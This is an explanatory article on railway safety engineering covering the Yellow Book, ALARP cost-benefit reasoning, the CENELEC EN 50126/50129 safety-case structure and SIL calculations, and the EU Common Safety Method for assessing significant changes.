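# Safety cases in railway engineering: the Yellow Book, EN 50126/50129 and the Common Safety Method

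## What is a railway safety case, and how did the Yellow Book say to build one?

A railway safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that part of a railway is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The part may be a signalling system, a fleet of trains, a piece of equipment or a rebuilt station. The people making the change write the argument, someone outside the project usually examines it, and whoever has authority over the line uses it to decide whether the new equipment may enter service.

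For most of their history, railways controlled danger through detailed rules, inherited designs and the lessons of past accidents. That approach suits technology that changes slowly. A new computer-based signalling system has no long service record, and its engineers cannot test every situation it will meet, so they have to explain why they believe it is safe. British railways began using safety cases in the 1990s, when the government privatised the national network and the industry adapted methods from nuclear power and offshore oil.

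The main British guide to writing a safety case was the Yellow Book. Railtrack, the company that owned the track and signalling after privatisation, published the third of its four issues as *Engineering Safety Management* (2000). Engineers used it well beyond Britain and still use much of its vocabulary.

### Hazards, failures and the hazard log

An interlocking is the logic that prevents conflicting train movements. Older ones use mechanical levers or electrical relays, and newer ones use computers. Before a signal can show a proceed aspect, the interlocking checks that the points ahead are locked in the right position, that the track is clear, and that no other train has permission to cross the route.

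A hazard is a system state that could contribute to an accident. For example, an interlocking might clear a signal while another train has a route across the junction. A collision follows only if a second train is near and both drivers notice too late. Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook* (2022), the current edition of the Yellow Book's international successor, describes a sequence in which causal factors lead to a hazard, and the hazard leads to an accident if a triggering event occurs and the barriers against it fail.

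The handbook places the hazard at the boundary of the system, the point at which the people responsible for it can no longer affect events. A company supplying an interlocking can do a great deal to prevent a false proceed signal, but it has little influence over how many trains use the junction or how fast they run. The choice of boundary therefore also determines what each party has to control.

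Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A false proceed signal carries more risk at a busy main-line junction than in a quiet yard, although the hazard is the same. Railtrack called something safe when its risk had fallen to an acceptable level, and added that this level might drop as better technology allowed further reductions.

Most of what engineers put in a safety case depends on the difference between random and systematic failures. A random failure comes from wear, variations in manufacture or stress from the environment. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay or circuit board will fail this way, but they can predict the failure rate across a large population. A systematic failure comes from a fault already in the design. If a programmer forgets to account for one combination of trains and points in an interlocking's logic, the interlocking will give the same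 wrong output every time that combination arises. A second computer running the same program won't prevent this failure, because it contains the same mistake.

All software failures are systematic, as Abbott Risk Consulting point out, and can be eliminated only by removing the fault that causes them. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail at random, but they have no comparable way to count undiscovered design errors. They rely instead on rigorous development and checking, and on designs that tolerate faults. Safety integrity levels, graded from 1 to 4, set how rigorous this work must be.

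Engineers keep track of this work in a hazard log, a running record of the hazards they have identified and what they have done about each. For the false proceed signal, an entry might list the possible causes (a failed output circuit, an error in the track layout data), the likely consequences, the measures chosen against each cause, the person responsible and the test reports showing that the measures work. The entry stays open until that evidence exists. Engineers also return to it when the design changes, because a change made for an unrelated reason can undo a safeguard.

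### The operator's safety case

Two kinds of document have been called a "safety case" on British railways. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 required every train operator, station operator and infrastructure controller to prepare a *railway safety case* and have it accepted before starting operations. This document described a whole organisation: its safety policy, its risk assessment, and how it monitored safety, organised itself to carry out the policy and made sure that its staff were competent. Once the safety case was accepted, the organisation had to follow it.

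An *engineering safety case* concerns one change to the railway, such as a new interlocking. An operator had to show in its railway safety case that it managed technical change systematically, and a good engineering safety case was evidence of that. From here on, "safety case" on its own means the engineering kind, as it did for Railtrack.

Under the 1994 arrangements, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, accepted the safety case of the infrastructure controller, Railtrack. Railtrack could in turn accept the safety cases of the train and station operators, so it judged the safety arrangements of companies that paid to use its tracks. New regulations in 2000 made HSE responsible for accepting the operators' safety cases.

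By then the regime was under public examination. In October 1999 two trains had collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London after one passed a red signal, and 31 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, had recommended safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster. In chapter 7 of part 2 of his Ladbroke Grove report (2001), he concluded that the railway should keep the operator's safety case and improve how the regime worked.

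A few years later, the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (ROGS) replaced the operator's safety case with a duty to maintain a safety management system. The rail regulator, ORR, said in guidance of December 2024 that it checks these systems when operators apply for safety certificates or authorisations, and again through later supervision. Much of what an operator once wrote in its safety case now belongs in its management system. The engineering safety case continued because ROGS did not remove the need to justify a new signalling system or train.

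### What the Yellow Book asked of a project

Railtrack published issue 1 of the Yellow Book in 1996 for its own purposes, as a single volume that gathered standards and internal work instructions for its customers and suppliers. Issue 2 followed in 1997, in four volumes, with more basic material for people managing safety engineering. For issue 3, in January 2000, Railtrack moved its company-specific procedures into separate publications and handed direction to a steering group from the railway inspectorate, London Underground, train and signalling manufacturers, a train operator, a leasing company and several consultancies. The group aligned the text with international standards and wrote the first volume in plain English for senior executives as well as engineers.

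The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body set up after Cullen's inquiry, took over the book and replaced issue 3 with issue 4 on 1 July 2007. The catalogue entry for RSSB's *Engineering Safety Management (The yellow Book) Fundamentals and Guidance* (2007) describes it as a handbook for people introducing engineering changes to the railway. The book was always advisory, and Railtrack stated at the front of issue 3 that following it might not be enough to ensure safety.

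Its core was a list of fundamentals, short statements of what any sound approach must include. Issue 3 sorted them under the organisation, the change and the project. Issue 4 had four groups:

- **Organisation:** clear safety responsibilities, a good safety culture, competent staff, control of suppliers, and communication between everyone whose work affects the risk.
- **Process:** planning the safety work, following good practice, keeping records, controlling which version of a design is current, and obtaining independent professional review.
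- **Risk assessment:** defining the work and its boundaries, finding the hazards and judging the risk from each.
- **Risk control:** reducing the risk, turning the chosen measures into safety requirements, collecting evidence that the system meets them, and obtaining approval.

The first two groups matter as much as the calculations in the third. Version control, for example, is administrative work, but the rest of the evidence is worth little without it. If an interlocking's software passes every test but the installers load an earlier version by mistake, the test results don't apply to the system controlling trains, and the safety case no longer holds.

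Railtrack's fundamentals allowed a project to do less than the full programme if its risk was very low, or if recognised standards covered that risk completely. Railtrack gave the example of ordinary office equipment, whose electrical safety people normally show by certifying it against electrical standards. Before relying on a standard, engineers had to check that the equipment was being used as intended, and that the standard covered all of the risk and fitted their situation.

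### Deciding when risk is low enough

When good practice could not settle the matter, Railtrack told engineers to estimate the total risk from the part of the railway being changed and place it in one of three regions. Nobody may accept a risk in the *intolerable* region. A risk in the *broadly acceptable* region needs no further reduction unless a reduction is available at reasonable cost, but it must be monitored to make sure it stays there. Engineers may accept a risk in the region between these two only after taking every reasonably practicable step to reduce it. This condition is usually called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

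HSE put approximate numbers on the boundaries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 statement of policy. It suggested that risk becomes intolerable above a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million a year, risk is broadly acceptable. Most railway decisions involve risks between these limits.

The test of reasonable practicability comes from British law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a Court of Appeal judgment in 1949, courts have read those words to mean that an employer may decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs slightly more than its estimated benefit.

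To make the comparison, engineers need to express the reduction in risk in money. They use the value of preventing a fatality, which is the amount that society is taken to be willing to spend on reducing many small risks so that, on average, one fewer person dies. Issue 3 gave HSE's benchmark of slightly under £1 million at 1998 prices, with advice to use a higher figure where public concern is high, as it is for major train accidents. Issue 4 used £1.5 million in appendix D's worked example, which compares ways of making a level crossing safer, only one of which passes.

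An example with invented, round figures shows how such a result comes about. A crossing causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or one every hundred years, and there are three possible improvements, each of which would last 30 years. Without any improvement, the crossing would cause an average of 0.3 deaths over that period. The safety benefit of each improvement is the number of deaths it would prevent multiplied by £1.5 million.

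| Measure (illustrative) | Cost | Deaths prevented in 30 years | Benefit at £1.5 million each | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better warning lights and signs | £50,000 | 0.10 | £150,000 | £0.5 million |
| Full barriers with obstacle detection | £2.4 million | 0.24 | £360,000 | £10 million |
| Bridge in place of the crossing | £6 million | 0.30 | £450,000 | £20 million |

The lights cost a third of their benefit, so the railway has to install them. The barriers cost nearly seven times their benefit and the bridge more than thirteen times. The bridge does worst even though it removes the most risk, because the test compares each measure's benefit with its cost.

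The order of the decisions also matters. Once the new lights are in place, only 0.2 expected deaths remain. If the barriers still prevent four-fifths of them, they prevent 0.16 deaths, and their cost per death prevented rises from £10 million to £15 million. Adopting a cheap measure first can therefore make a more effective one too expensive to justify, which gives engineers a reason to compare combinations as well as single options.

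This kind of calculation is less exact than it looks. The benefit depends on an estimated accident rate, often based on few events, and on a judgment of how drivers will respond to new lights. Neither the Act nor the courts have fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Railtrack called all such benchmarks rough reflections of society's values and advised caution where the risk was uncertain. As a simple check, it told engineers that if a change would increase risk, they had probably not reduced risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

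The £1.5 million figure is out of date, but the method is still in use. RSSB's *Safety Risk Management* pages give railway companies guidance on cost-benefit analysis and a spreadsheet tool that applies the current value of preventing a fatality.

### Setting out the argument for a new train

A safety case must connect its evidence, such as estimates, test reports and a hazard log, to the claim that the evidence is meant to support. Readers can easily lose that connection in a long report, so Issue 4 of the Yellow Book recommended drawing it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a method that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A GSN diagram starts with one claim at the top and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. Other symbols record the context, the assumptions and the reasoning behind each step.

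RSSB illustrated the notation with an argument that a new train is acceptably safe. In words, an illustrative argument for the same claim might run as follows:

- **Top claim:** the train is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the stated routes. The context attached to this claim defines the train, the routes and what "acceptably safe" means.
  - **Claim 1:** the project has found the train's hazards. *Evidence:* records of hazard workshops, accident data from similar trains, the hazard log.
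  - **Claim 2:** the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
    - **Claim 2a:** the train can stop within the distance that the signalling allows. *Evidence:* brake calculations and track tests.
    - **Claim 2b:** a fire will not spread before passengers can leave. *Evidence:* material test certificates and an evacuation trial.
  - **Claim 3:** the trains delivered match the design that the engineers assessed. *Evidence:* inspection and configuration records.
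  - **Claim 4:** the operator can keep the train safe in service. *Evidence:* maintenance instructions, training records and a list of operating restrictions.

A reader can trace upwards from any piece of evidence to see why it matters, or work down from the top, looking for a claim with nothing beneath it. If the engineers had forgotten claim 3, the gap would be easier to spot here than in several hundred pages of prose.

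RSSB cautioned that a tidy diagram does not make a good argument. For example, if the engineers ran the brake tests under claim 2a only on dry rails, they have not shown that the train will stop in time on wet leaves, yet the diagram would look the same. A reviewer still has to read the test report and check whether it supports the claim. Claim 1 is even harder to check, because a list of identified hazards cannot prove that none were missed.

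The notation was also part of RSSB's response to the excessive size and cost of safety cases. RSSB warned of this problem in issue 4 and advised project teams to match their effort to the risk and structure the document more clearly. The problem continued after the Yellow Book. Looking back on two decades of practice in *International Engineering Safety Management*, Cheeseman and Davis (2013) complained of "paper mountains" where readers needed concise information. They also found that safety engineers often started work after the key design decisions, when serious findings were expensive to act on, and that project teams then blamed the safety case for delays and overspending.

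### Withdrawal and the international handbook

RSSB withdrew the Yellow Book on 1 January 2012. Its catalogue records the date but no reason. The likely one is that the Common Safety Method, a European regulation adopted in 2009, already gave main-line companies a binding process for assessing the risk of significant changes, and a separate British guide to much the same task could have confused them. Later in 2012 the regulator used similar reasoning about another domestic requirement. ORR's *Consultation on the Miscellaneous Amendments Regulations* (2012) proposed that main-line operators should no longer have to carry out the "safety verification" required by ROGS, because they would otherwise do the same work twice.

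The change left engineers with practical questions, including whether ALARP still applied. In *The world after Yellow Book*, presented at a London seminar, Bearfield (2013) explained how the old guidance differed from the European method and how ALARP aligns with the European principles for accepting risk.

It also left a gap outside the European Union, where railways had used the Yellow Book by choice. Topham (2013), in *The International Engineering Safety Management Guidance*, told Australian signalling engineers that the book was no longer supported and that a new publication would replace it. This was international Engineering Safety Management (iESM). A British consultancy, Technical Programme Delivery, wrote it with backing from Hong Kong's MTR Corporation and launched it in April 2013. Davis, a former chair of the Yellow Book's steering group, was the first chair of the working group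 that oversaw it. The writers removed the bias towards any one country's law and made the guidance free.

The iESM guidance also changed how engineers choose their methods. Users of the Yellow Book had tended to estimate risk explicitly, and critics found the earlier guidance too onerous for low-risk projects. Under iESM, engineers decide for each hazard whether to apply a recognised standard, compare their system with a similar one already known to be safe, or estimate the risk. A single project can use all three methods. Cheeseman and Davis kept the old warning that complying with standards does not guarantee safety. They gave the new example of modern platform lighting, which may comply with every current rule and still dazzle a driver coming out of a long tunnel.

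Abbott Risk Consulting now publish the handbook and acknowledge its debt to the Yellow Book's contributors. They advise project teams to start looking for hazards in the concept phase, before anyone has written a requirements specification, and to agree the scope and format of the safety evidence with the approving body during design.

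## What must a signalling safety case contain under the CENELEC standards?

The Yellow Book gave advice for any engineering change on a railway. For electronic signalling, European suppliers and railways follow more prescriptive standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. These standards specify the headings of the safety case and how independent the people who check it must be. They also specify which methods engineers must use, depending on the failure rate the railway can tolerate.

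### The three standards

EN 50126 covers the management of reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over the life of any railway system. Its 2017 edition divides that life into twelve phases. Engineers first develop a concept, define the system and its surroundings, analyse the risk and specify the requirements (phases 1 to 4). They then choose an architecture, divide the requirements among its parts, and design, manufacture and integrate the equipment (5 to 8). They validate the complete system and submit it for acceptance (9 and 10). Phase 11 is operation and maintenance, and phase 12 is decommissioning. The work need not follow this order strictly. When Müller, Drewes and colleagues turned an earlier, fourteen-phase edition into a flow chart in *The Formal Representation of the Safety Case Processes*, they had to work out from practical knowledge which tasks could run in parallel.

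EN 50128 covers how to specify, write, test and maintain software. Its successor, EN 50716:2023, also applies to software on trains, which used to have its own standard.

EN 50129 covers complete electronic signalling systems, including their hardware and safety case. CENELEC approved a new edition in April 2026, and BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British version. BSI will withdraw the 2018 edition on 31 May 2029. The new edition updates the rules on cybersecurity, engineering tools and tests of a system in operation. It also has a separate clause on the safety report for functions at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. Railways don't necessarily have to apply the new edition to equipment they accepted earlier, but they should apply it to modifications where reasonably practicable.

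### The six parts of the safety case

The six parts in the table come from the 2018 edition, as published by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018). The 2026 edition keeps separate clauses for the structure of the safety case and for the technical safety report, and BSI's list of significant changes includes none to the six parts.

| Part | Question it answers | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | What exactly does this safety case cover? | Description of the equipment, version numbers of its documents and software |
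| 2. Quality management report | Did the company control its work well enough to limit mistakes? | Audits, inspection records, control of suppliers |
| 3. Safety management report | Did the project look for hazards and deal with them systematically? | Safety plan, hazard log, records of competence and checking |
| 4. Technical safety report | Why is the design safe, even when something breaks? | Calculations, fault analyses, test results |
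| 5. Related safety cases | Which other safety cases does this one rely on, and has the project met their conditions? | References, list of conditions with evidence for each |
| 6. Conclusion | Is the system adequately safe, and under what conditions? | Summary of the argument |

Most of the engineering is in part 4, the technical safety report. After an introduction, the report covers *correct operation*, meaning how the system behaves when nothing has failed. The supplier describes the architecture and every interface, then shows that the hardware and software meet the requirements. For an interlocking, this would include tests that each route locks the right points and blocks every conflicting route.

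The section on *effects of faults* covers what happens when hardware fails. The supplier analyses single faults first, then how the system detects them, what it does next and what happens if further faults follow. CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50506-2:2009*, a guide to an earlier edition of EN 50129, describes three ways to make a design fail safely. In *inherent* fail-safety, the physics of a component prevents dangerous failure, as in a signalling relay that drops open under its own weight when it loses power. In *composite* fail-safety, two or more channels must agree before the system permits anything. In *reactive* fail-safety, one channel performs the function while a separate check detects faults and quickly forces a safe state, such as a red signal. The section must also explain what protects the railway if a systematic fault remains despite all the checks.

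*External influences* include temperature, vibration, electrical interference and altitude. The safety case is valid only within the limits the supplier has specified, so an interlocking approved for a heated equipment room has no safety case for an unheated cabinet in northern Sweden. External influences also include unauthorised access, either physical or through a network. Operators want to install security updates quickly, but safety software needs thorough testing and approval before any change.

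The supplier next lists the *safety-related application conditions*, the rules that users must follow for the safety case to remain valid. The report ends with the results of *qualification tests* under operational conditions. The railway and the supplier agree how long the tests should last, depending on how new and complex the system is. Until the tests are complete, the railway needs extra precautions, because some of the safety evidence does not yet exist.

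### How safety cases build on one another

Writing all this from scratch for every station would be wasteful, since most stations in a country can use the same equipment and signalling rules. EN 50129 therefore allows three kinds of safety case:

- A **generic product** safety case covers reusable equipment, such as an interlocking computer, without assuming a particular use.
- A **generic application** safety case covers a class of uses, such as interlockings for one country's stations. It includes the signalling rules and the process for preparing each station's data.
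- A **specific application** safety case covers one installation. Engineers show that its track data are correct, that the installers built what the designers specified, and that the system passed its tests on site.

An application-specific case can refer to the generic cases for everything they already establish, but entry into service still depends on the application-specific case. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, accepts only this type of case as support for approval, according to its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*.

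Application conditions connect the three safety cases. Suppose the maker of an interlocking computer assumes that someone will test its emergency shutdown circuit once a year. The maker cannot carry out that test, so it records the test as a condition in the product safety case. The engineers who write the generic application case cannot carry it out either, so they pass the condition on. At the station, the project team gives the condition to the maintenance company, which adds the test to its schedule. At every step, engineers must either prove that they have met a condition or hand it to a named recipient.

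Each condition must relate to at least one hazard, and its recipient must be able to understand it without consulting other documents. The text published by NEN warns that suppliers may issue conditions that they could have avoided through better design, or that no user could reasonably follow. Worse, people may believe that they have applied a condition when nobody has.

Cross-acceptance means that an authority in one country relies on an assessment from another without repeating it. EN 50129 permits this for generic products and generic applications, but not for specific applications. A German assessment of an interlocking computer is equally valid for the same computer in Denmark, but it doesn't cover the track layout, cabling or maintenance of a Danish station. Generic applications are probably harder to cross-accept than generic products, because they contain signalling rules that differ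 between countries.

### The independent safety assessor

Under the standard, a system's designer may not also act as its verifier, who checks the output of each phase, or as its validator, who judges whether the finished system meets its safety requirements and suits its intended use. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator also may not report to the project manager.

The independent safety assessor (ISA) is outside the project team but may work for the supplier, the infrastructure manager or the operator. The ISA judges whether the project followed the standard, whether its safety process was adequate and whether the system is fit for its purpose. As well as reading the safety case, the ISA can interview staff, audit the work, watch tests and inspect equipment. The railway receives the ISA's report with the safety case and decides whether to accept the system. The assessment body under the Common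 Safety Method has a separate legal role.

### From a hazard to a SIL

Engineers start with a hazard and work out the safety integrity level of each function that could cause it. The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows a driver how fast and how far the train may go, and brakes the train if it exceeds either limit. The ERTMS Users Group (2022) defines the core hazard of ETCS as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". Because the definition covers only the limits advised to ETCS, a hazard caused by false information from an interlocking is attributed to the interlocking.

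An illustrative calculation for this hazard has four steps:

1. **Tolerable accident rate.** The railway decides that it can tolerate 6 × 10⁻¹¹ accidents per train-hour from this hazard. On a network that runs 10 million train-hours a year, this is one accident in about 1,700 years.
2. **Tolerable hazard rate (THR).** Analysts estimate that one occurrence in 100 would lead to an accident, because usually no other train is near. The THR is therefore 100 times higher, at 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one occurrence in about 17 years across the network.
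3. **Tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR).** Two functions could each cause the hazard alone: the trackside computer that works out how far the train may go, and the on-board computer that supervises its speed. Their failure rates add up, so the engineers allow each 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
4. **SIL.** The engineers look up this rate in the standard's table and find SIL 4 for both functions.

| TFFR, per hour and per function | Level |
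|---|---|
| At least 10⁻⁹ and below 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 |
| At least 10⁻⁸ and below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |
| At least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| At least 10⁻⁶ and below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ or higher | Basic Integrity |

If a function needs a rate below 10⁻⁹, engineers must either split it into independent functions or combine SIL 4 methods with other protection. The railway, not EN 50129, sets the tolerable hazard rates, according to the law and its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Common Safety Method supplies some legal design targets.

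### Why use two channels?

A single computer might suffer a hardware failure once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is thousands of times too high for the ETCS functions above. Designers often solve this with composite fail-safety, in which two channels calculate separately and the system goes to a safe state if they disagree. A dangerous output then requires both channels to fail, the second before the system has detected the first failure and gone to a safe state.

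Suppose that detection and the move to a safe state together take one hour. Channel A fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the chance that channel B also fails in the following hour is about 10⁻⁵. Double failures that begin with A therefore occur at 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Those that begin with B occur equally often, so the total is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (1 + 1) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

In general, the rate is approximately the product of the two channels' failure rates, multiplied by the sum of the times for which a fault in each channel can persist. Annex B of EN 50129 covers both parts of the calculation: the times for detecting a fault and enforcing a safe state, and the combination of two independent items. The calculation is cautious in that it treats every double failure as dangerous.

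The time for which a fault persists has a large effect:

| Time from fault to safe state, in each channel | Rate of double failure per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A designer can therefore greatly improve the figure just by making the channels compare results more often. *Safety allocations methodology for a new train* (2017) points out that this deals only with random failures.

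The calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1% of a channel's failures have a cause that makes both channels fail at once in the same dangerous way, such as a surge in a shared power supply. These shared failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the rate calculated above, and put the system in the SIL 2 band. The system stays below the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour only if fewer than about one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause.

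Identical channels share any software mistake, so engineers may not give them a lower SIL than the function they perform together. Both channels therefore need SIL 4 software, even though looking up 10⁻⁵ in the table would suggest that each needs only Basic Integrity.

Engineers can assign lower safety integrity levels to two functions only if the functions are different, each can prevent the hazard alone, and neither relies on the other's output. The barriers and warning lights at a level crossing qualify if no common fault can disable both.

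### What testing and service experience can show

Testing cannot establish a SIL 4 failure rate before a system enters service. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need to run the system without failure for about 3/λ hours, because a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long.

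Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 × 10⁹ operating hours without a dangerous failure. One unit would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 units running continuously would need 340. Even demonstrating 10⁻⁸, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band, would take those 1,000 units 34 years.

Suppliers sometimes offer years of trouble-free service as evidence instead, which is called a *proven-in-use* argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out when the statistics behind such an argument are valid. The old and new environments must be similar, and somebody must have recorded every failure and every hour of use. A corrected program usually counts as a different product, so its hours of use start again from zero after each bug fix. The paper illustrates the first condition with the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first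 flight in 1996. Its navigation software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than the software could handle.

Schäbe and Braband give 300,000 hours without dangerous failure as the minimum for a SIL 1 claim. They also quote the 2003 edition of EN 50129, which recommends one million hours of operation, with at least two years' experience, for SIL 3 and SIL 4. By the 3/λ rule, a million failure-free hours support a rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. Such experience can add confidence to a SIL 4 safety case, but it is not enough to justify the claim by itself.

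### Controlling the faults that nobody can count

Engineers cannot calculate or test for such low rates of systematic failure, so the standards control how they work. EN 50129 has tables of techniques for each SIL, covering specification, design, checking and maintenance. A higher SIL calls for more rigorous methods and more independence between the people involved. To claim SIL 4, a supplier must meet both the numerical target for random failures and the requirements for quality management, safety management and technical design.

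This evidence shows that competent people used methods that the industry trusts, and that others checked their work. It doesn't measure how many faults remain. Once engineers have applied the methods for a SIL, they leave systematic failures out of the calculation that compares the system with its TFFR. The actual rate of dangerous failure could therefore be higher than the calculated rate. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a dangerous design fault went undetected during approval. The methods also don't help if the requirements are wrong. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Application Notes 9* (2022) stresses that safety integrity depends on people with the right technical and railway knowledge defining the correct requirements.

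The link between methods and failure rates began as expert opinion. Short, in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, notes that EN 50128 prescribes the same software measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of ten. Short tried to test the link against service records. Four types of interlocking and onboard ETCS equipment had accumulated about 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, with no known accident caused by their failure. Short obtained an upper limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour by assuming that one accident had occurred. The 95% rule used above would give a limit three times higher.

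Most unsafe failures cause no accident, so the failure rate could be much higher. In Britain, trains had passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances about 500 times for each resulting accident. Short took a range of 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, which implies a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the band for SIL 2. These rates are upper limits, because they assume an accident that did not happen and the count omitted many systems for lack of data. Adding rough guesses for the missing equipment lowered the estimate to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Manufacturers and railways hold failure records that could narrow the range, but they seldom publish them.

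## How does the Common Safety Method decide whether a change is safe enough?

EN 50129 leaves it to the railway and the law to set how much risk is acceptable. For main lines in the EU and Great Britain, much of the relevant law is in the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment. The current text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which replaced the 2009 regulation. It prescribes a single process for managing changes to equipment, operating rules and organisations.

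Besides making changes safe, the EU wanted to stop people using safety as a "virtuous barrier" to keep competitors out of the rail market, according to *Managing Change*, an RSSB paper (Dacre and Lane, 2014). If every country assesses risk in the same way, a supplier shouldn't have to repeat the assessment in each one.

The regulation requires a process and evidence of the results, but it does not mention safety cases. A CENELEC safety case can supply much of that evidence. Bearfield (2022) notes that standards such as EN 50126 contain the detailed approach for meeting the regulatory requirements. For a new interlocking, the safety case already includes a system definition, a hazard log and proof that the design meets its requirements. The regulation also applies to changes that have no EN 50129 safety case, such as a reorganisation of maintenance teams.

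### Does the full process apply?

The organisation making the change is the *proposer*. It is usually a train operator or infrastructure manager, but it can be a manufacturer or a company that maintains vehicles. The proposer first decides whether the change could affect safety. If not, it records its reasons and the process ends.

If the change could affect safety, the proposer must decide by expert judgement whether it is *significant*. Article 4 has six criteria:

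- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** what is new to the railway industry, and what is new to this organisation.
- **Complexity:** how complex the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the proposer would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether the proposer would be unable to return to the old system.
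- **Additionality:** whether the change is significant in combination with recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant.

The regulation does not set weights or thresholds for these criteria. ORR's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) suggests starting with additionality, to establish how much has really changed. The proposer then weighs uncertainty (novelty and complexity) against the consequence of failure, and uses monitoring and reversibility to decide doubtful cases.

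Dacre and Lane give the example of an operator that planned to run its trains without guards. Other companies already did so, but the operator treated the change as significant because the arrangement was new to it and mistakes when trains leave a station can kill people.

Only a significant change requires the full process and an independent assessment, so proposers have a reason to decide that a change is not significant. The assessment body cannot challenge that decision. The main safeguards are that the proposer must justify it in writing, that ORR may inspect how the proposer reached it, and that nobody may split a significant change into small pieces to avoid the process. SaRS's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021) makes clear that a proposer must also control the risks of a non-significant change. In Britain, other safety law also requires a risk assessment for such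 a change.

### Defining the system and finding its hazards

For a significant change, the proposer starts by writing a system definition that describes the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces and environment. The definition also lists existing safety measures and the assumptions that limit the assessment. ORR expects it to cover normal running, emergencies and operation with some equipment out of use.

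A competent team then looks systematically for every reasonably foreseeable hazard and enters each in a *hazard record*, the regulation's name for a hazard log. The team may set aside hazards whose risk is broadly acceptable. ORR's examples are a meteorite strike, which is extremely unlikely, and a paper cut, which does almost no harm. ORR expects few hazards to qualify. The team must justify each exclusion and check that the excluded risks together stay below a defined proportion of the total risk, so that a proposer can't exclude a serious risk by dividing it into many small ones.

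### Three ways to accept a risk

The proposer must show that the risk from each remaining hazard is acceptable, using one or more of three *risk acceptance principles*. The proposer chooses which to use, and the assessment body may not impose one.

A *code of practice* is a written set of rules that controls specific hazards. It must be relevant to the hazard, available to assessment bodies and widely recognised in the railway industry. A proposer can use rules from another industry if the assessment body accepts the justification. If the code controls the hazard, the regulation treats the risk as acceptable without further analysis. For example, European structural standards specify the impact forces that a footbridge's supports must withstand if they are within 5 metres of the centre of the track. An engineer who designs the supports for those forces can close the hazard of a derailed train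 bringing down the bridge.

A *reference system* is an existing system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must resemble those of the new system. The operator removing its guards used as its reference a company with three years' experience of driver-only trains on comparable lines. It still had to examine each platform, and chose mirrors, cameras or extra lighting to suit each one. After launch, sunlight made some of the monitors hard to read, so the operator fitted hoods and colour screens. Incident reports fell by 80% between the six-month and twelve-month reviews. For equipment that must fail very rarely, ORR also wants evidence of how the reference system's engineers developed it, because service history alone is unlikely to be enough.

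The third principle, *explicit risk estimation*, covers hazards that the other two do not. The proposer estimates the risk, in words or numbers, and compares it with a criterion from EU law or national rules. In Britain, the usual criterion is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

Dacre and Lane's simplified footbridge example shows how the principles can lead to different answers. The infrastructure manager suspected that fully complying with the structural standards at one station would cost too much. It had built cheaper bridges elsewhere, but could not use them as reference systems because train speeds and the curve of the track made a derailment more dangerous at this station. It therefore estimated the risk explicitly and compared several designs with the basic bridge.

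Strengthening the supports, though not to the full standard, had a benefit worth half its cost. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the manager judged that this cost was not grossly disproportionate and that the law required the work. A wall that met the standard would have added a benefit worth only a tenth of its extra cost, so the manager left it out. Following the code of practice would have produced a safer, more expensive bridge, but either bridge would have been legally acceptable. The manager had to use judgement as well as the calculation, because no rule specifies that a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.5 passes and 0.1 fails.

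### The legal design targets

Explicit estimation allowed countries to require different failure rates for the same electronic product. Regulation (EU) 2015/1136 therefore added two *harmonised design targets* to the method.

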